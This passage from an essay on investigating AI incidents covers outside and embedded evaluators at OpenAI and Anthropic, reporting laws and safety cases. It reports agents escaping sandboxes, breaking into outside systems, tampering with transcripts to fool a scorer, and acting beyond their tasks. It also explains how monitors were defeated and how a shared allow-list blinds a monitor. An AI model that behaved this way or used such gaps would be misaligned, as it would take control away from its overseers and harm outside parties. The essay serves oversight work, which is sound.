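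As The Decoder describes the proposals, investigators would first establish the extent of the misbehaviour by asking which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for causes in training, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would reliably remove the cause. The last question is the closest to double-loop learning, because a developer that cannot answer it has repaired the sandbox without knowing whether the cause is gone.

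The investigators at OpenAI had less access than METR had asked for:

| Access METR proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | The main prototype was unavailable |
| Full transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, with some activity missing |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions, but OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope |
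| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |

METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests would give better evidence about causes than reading transcripts, but they would be slow. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and proposed narrower early inquiries to give the public the basic facts sooner.

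Anthropic offered broader terms in September. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate the break-ins by Claude models, with an option for both sides to extend it. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no report on these incidents as of 23 November.

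Anthropic found its fourth incident before METR's investigation started, because it was assembling transcripts for METR. This is the best evidence from either company that outsiders can lead a developer to correct a belief. Anthropic had thought it knew which of its tests had reached the internet, and it discovered the error itself while gathering records for outsiders to check.

Outsiders can also test a safeguard before it fails. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March, covering only some of its monitoring and security systems, and had also found weaknesses. A Claude model had already broken into an outside system in January, and Anthropic did not find out until after its July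 search.

### Evaluators inside the company

The OpenAI investigation began after the harm. Dario Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a developer all the time. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models in training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and check whether the company kept its safety commitments.

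Several OpenAI employees knew about the message board, but nobody connected the sightings or stopped the work. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in May might have heard about the board while people still saw it as a curiosity, which would be an advantage over an investigator who arrives in July with a list of permitted dates. But the evaluator would have helped only by telling people who could connect the sightings or stop the work.

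By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

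Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic created three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had just corrected its published rating on this subject, so an outsider's freedom to disagree would be especially useful there. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

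Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can publish its criticism but cannot make Anthropic stop a training run.

OpenAI agreed in September to accept similar evaluators but had still not presented its own plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That month it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI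 disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would learn less from interviews, however good their formal access. METR's conditions for developers, published in October, include private interviews with staff.

### Commercial ties and control of the text

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter listing conditions for evaluators' independence, including that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial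 business" with the leading AI companies and should accept no reward that depends on their findings.

Accenture does not meet the first of those conditions. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A harsh finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Readers would have reason to question a favourable report, though this does not show that Faculty's staff would suppress a harsh finding.

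Anthropic replied that the work was urgent and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said evaluators were useful only if people could trust what they reported. Neither answer removes the conflict of interest. The letter's condition also has a drawback, because a consulting firm with many AI specialists may already work with most large AI companies.

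David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The free computing it used at OpenAI was worth less than 1 per cent of the roughly $71 million in commitments it had recently raised, so it probably depends on developers more for access than for money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know such privileged access involves a trade-off (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*).

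The same article reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October, weeks after both had publicly promised editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

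The concern about secrets is reasonable, since a rival could copy a training method from a careless report. But someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as secret can also show how risky a model is. METR's November report on the pace of development, for example, left out its more detailed estimates because of Anthropic's redactions. An organisation can learn from a finding that the public cannot check, but outsiders cannot then tell whether its response was adequate.

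### What developers have to report

A legal duty to report could bring a near miss to people outside the company even if nobody had invited them in. The main rules differ in what they cover:

| Rule | Status | Near misses | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Only some cases of deception by a model | Covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Not covered | Not covered before release |
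| US federal practices on control incidents | Voluntary | Covered | Covered |
| White House disclosure demand | Demand, not a statute | Unclear | Apparently covered |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Under the law as enacted, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test intended to provoke it. It is debatable whether the July agents' tampering with transcripts would qualify. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned about fooling an automated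 scorer, not people.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a near miss does not count. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

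The Next Web points out that these duties apply only once a model is on the market, and that the main model in the July breach, a prototype confined to research, never was. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not confined to research, also took part, so the duties might have applied through that model. The gap is still serious for near misses, because developers give their newest models difficult tasks long before customers use them.

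The American rules changed in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website when a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) describes the federal response in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days, the federal standards institute NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents.

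The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. It counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected. They define a control near miss as an event that was not a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By this definition, the message board and internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May were probably already a control incident, although nothing seemed to have come of them. Developers who use the definition would have to judge an event by which control failed, even if it ended well.

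The practices also call for logs that are hard to tamper with, a root-cause analysis and stronger controls before the system resumes work. These requirements are sensible, but they cannot make a company notice an incident sooner. In another case, a model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

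Hoefer also warns that a candid report would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as an engineer. Pilots who report their mistakes to NASA get some protection from punishment, and developers would probably report more frankly under the federal practices if they had similar protection. But full immunity would remove a reason to prevent incidents. At least one outside investigator, Alabama's attorney general, can already compel answers and has sent OpenAI a subpoena.

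### How a safety case exposes an assumption

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model is safe to train overnight". Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each, and list their assumptions. If an incident later casts doubt on one of these smaller claims or assumptions, readers can see which larger claim depended on it.

OpenAI assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, which the escape of 20 September 2026 disproved. It also assumed that monitors would detect any successful attempt, and this held for the agent that escaped. But the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, so detection gave less protection than the company had thought. An incident can therefore show that an assumption is false, or that the safety case depends on an assumption its writers had not tested.

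At the end of that month OpenAI proposed safety cases as a long-term aim for its new training rules, but did not commit to having one for every run. The proposal's value depends on details such as who can reject a safety case and whether a failed assumption automatically stops the work. If the same managers write the safety case, judge it and decide when to resume, they can respond to a failed assumption by rewording the case just as easily as by fixing the system.

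Safety cases have failed badly in older industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the document as paperwork. NASA used the same reasoning when it argued from 112 shuttle flights. Writing an assumption down is therefore of little use unless somebody tries to disprove it.

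### An invented incident, worked through

Suppose an AI developer trains coding agents overnight in a sandbox. Agents can download software from 200 approved addresses, and a filter should stop them from sending data out. A separate monitor watches for anything that gets past the filter. On 1 March, before training begins, the developer completes a one-page record:

| Entry | What the developer writes |
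|---|---|
| Assumption | If data get past the filter, the monitor will raise an alert within five minutes |
| Observation that would count against it | Any outgoing data that the monitor does not flag in that time, harmful or not |
| Decision that rests on it | Training runs overnight with one engineer on call at home |
| Person able to stop work | The on-call engineer, without permission; only the head of security can approve a restart |
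| Re-examination | 1 June, or immediately after such an observation |

On 12 April an agent cannot find a file it needs and posts a request for it on a public programming forum, which is one of the 200 approved addresses. The monitor raises no alert. An engineer working late on a storage fault happens to notice the traffic and calls the on-call engineer, who stops the run. The post contains only the name of a file.

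In an ordinary review, the team might remove the forum from the list, note that no secrets had leaked and resume training the next night. The record makes that harder because the team had agreed in March that an unflagged message would count against the assumption whether or not it caused harm. Overnight training therefore has to stop, or somebody has to stay and watch it.

The reviewers then ask why both defences failed, and find that the filter and the monitor use the same list of approved addresses, so the monitor ignores anything the filter wrongly allows. The developer had treated them as two barriers, but for those 200 addresses it had only one. Engineers rebuild the monitor to examine what agents send as well as where they send it.

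Before restarting unattended training, the head of security asks for 60 staged escapes and says that even one miss will be too many. If the new monitor missed one escape in 20, it would catch all 60 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that it misses fewer than that. But the staged escapes have to use approved addresses, because the old monitor could have caught all 60 at forbidden addresses without anyone discovering its fault.

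The new monitor misses two. The developer keeps an engineer on site at night and sets another test for 1 June. This is belief-changing learning because the developer has changed both the assumption and the decision that rested on it. If the original monitor had raised an alert within two minutes on 12 April, and the engineer had stopped the run, the same forum post would have supported the assumption. The developer could then have repaired the filter and reasonably continued training overnight.

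The accountability experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed give some support for writing the assumption down in advance. But those experiments concerned judgement in general, and nobody appears to have tested a record like this one in real incident reviews. The case for naming an observation that would contradict the assumption is mostly logical, because a belief that no result could count against cannot be supported by any result. OpenAI's response in September is one real example of both steps working together.

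Field observation supports giving people authority to stop work. Junior sailors on aircraft carriers had this authority and used it, while at OpenAI in June staff understood an alert fairly well and let the test continue. Neither case shows how much difference the rule makes alone. Individual cases also support linking the assumption to a decision, but the evidence for setting a re-examination date is only indirect. The survey of Dutch safety professionals suggests that organisations often neglect evaluation, but it does not show that setting a date would make them do it.

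An outside evaluator could make the record harder to evade by keeping a dated copy, choosing some of the staged escapes and checking that an engineer was on site at night. This approach is untested, but it would require much less access than a full investigation and reveal few trade secrets.
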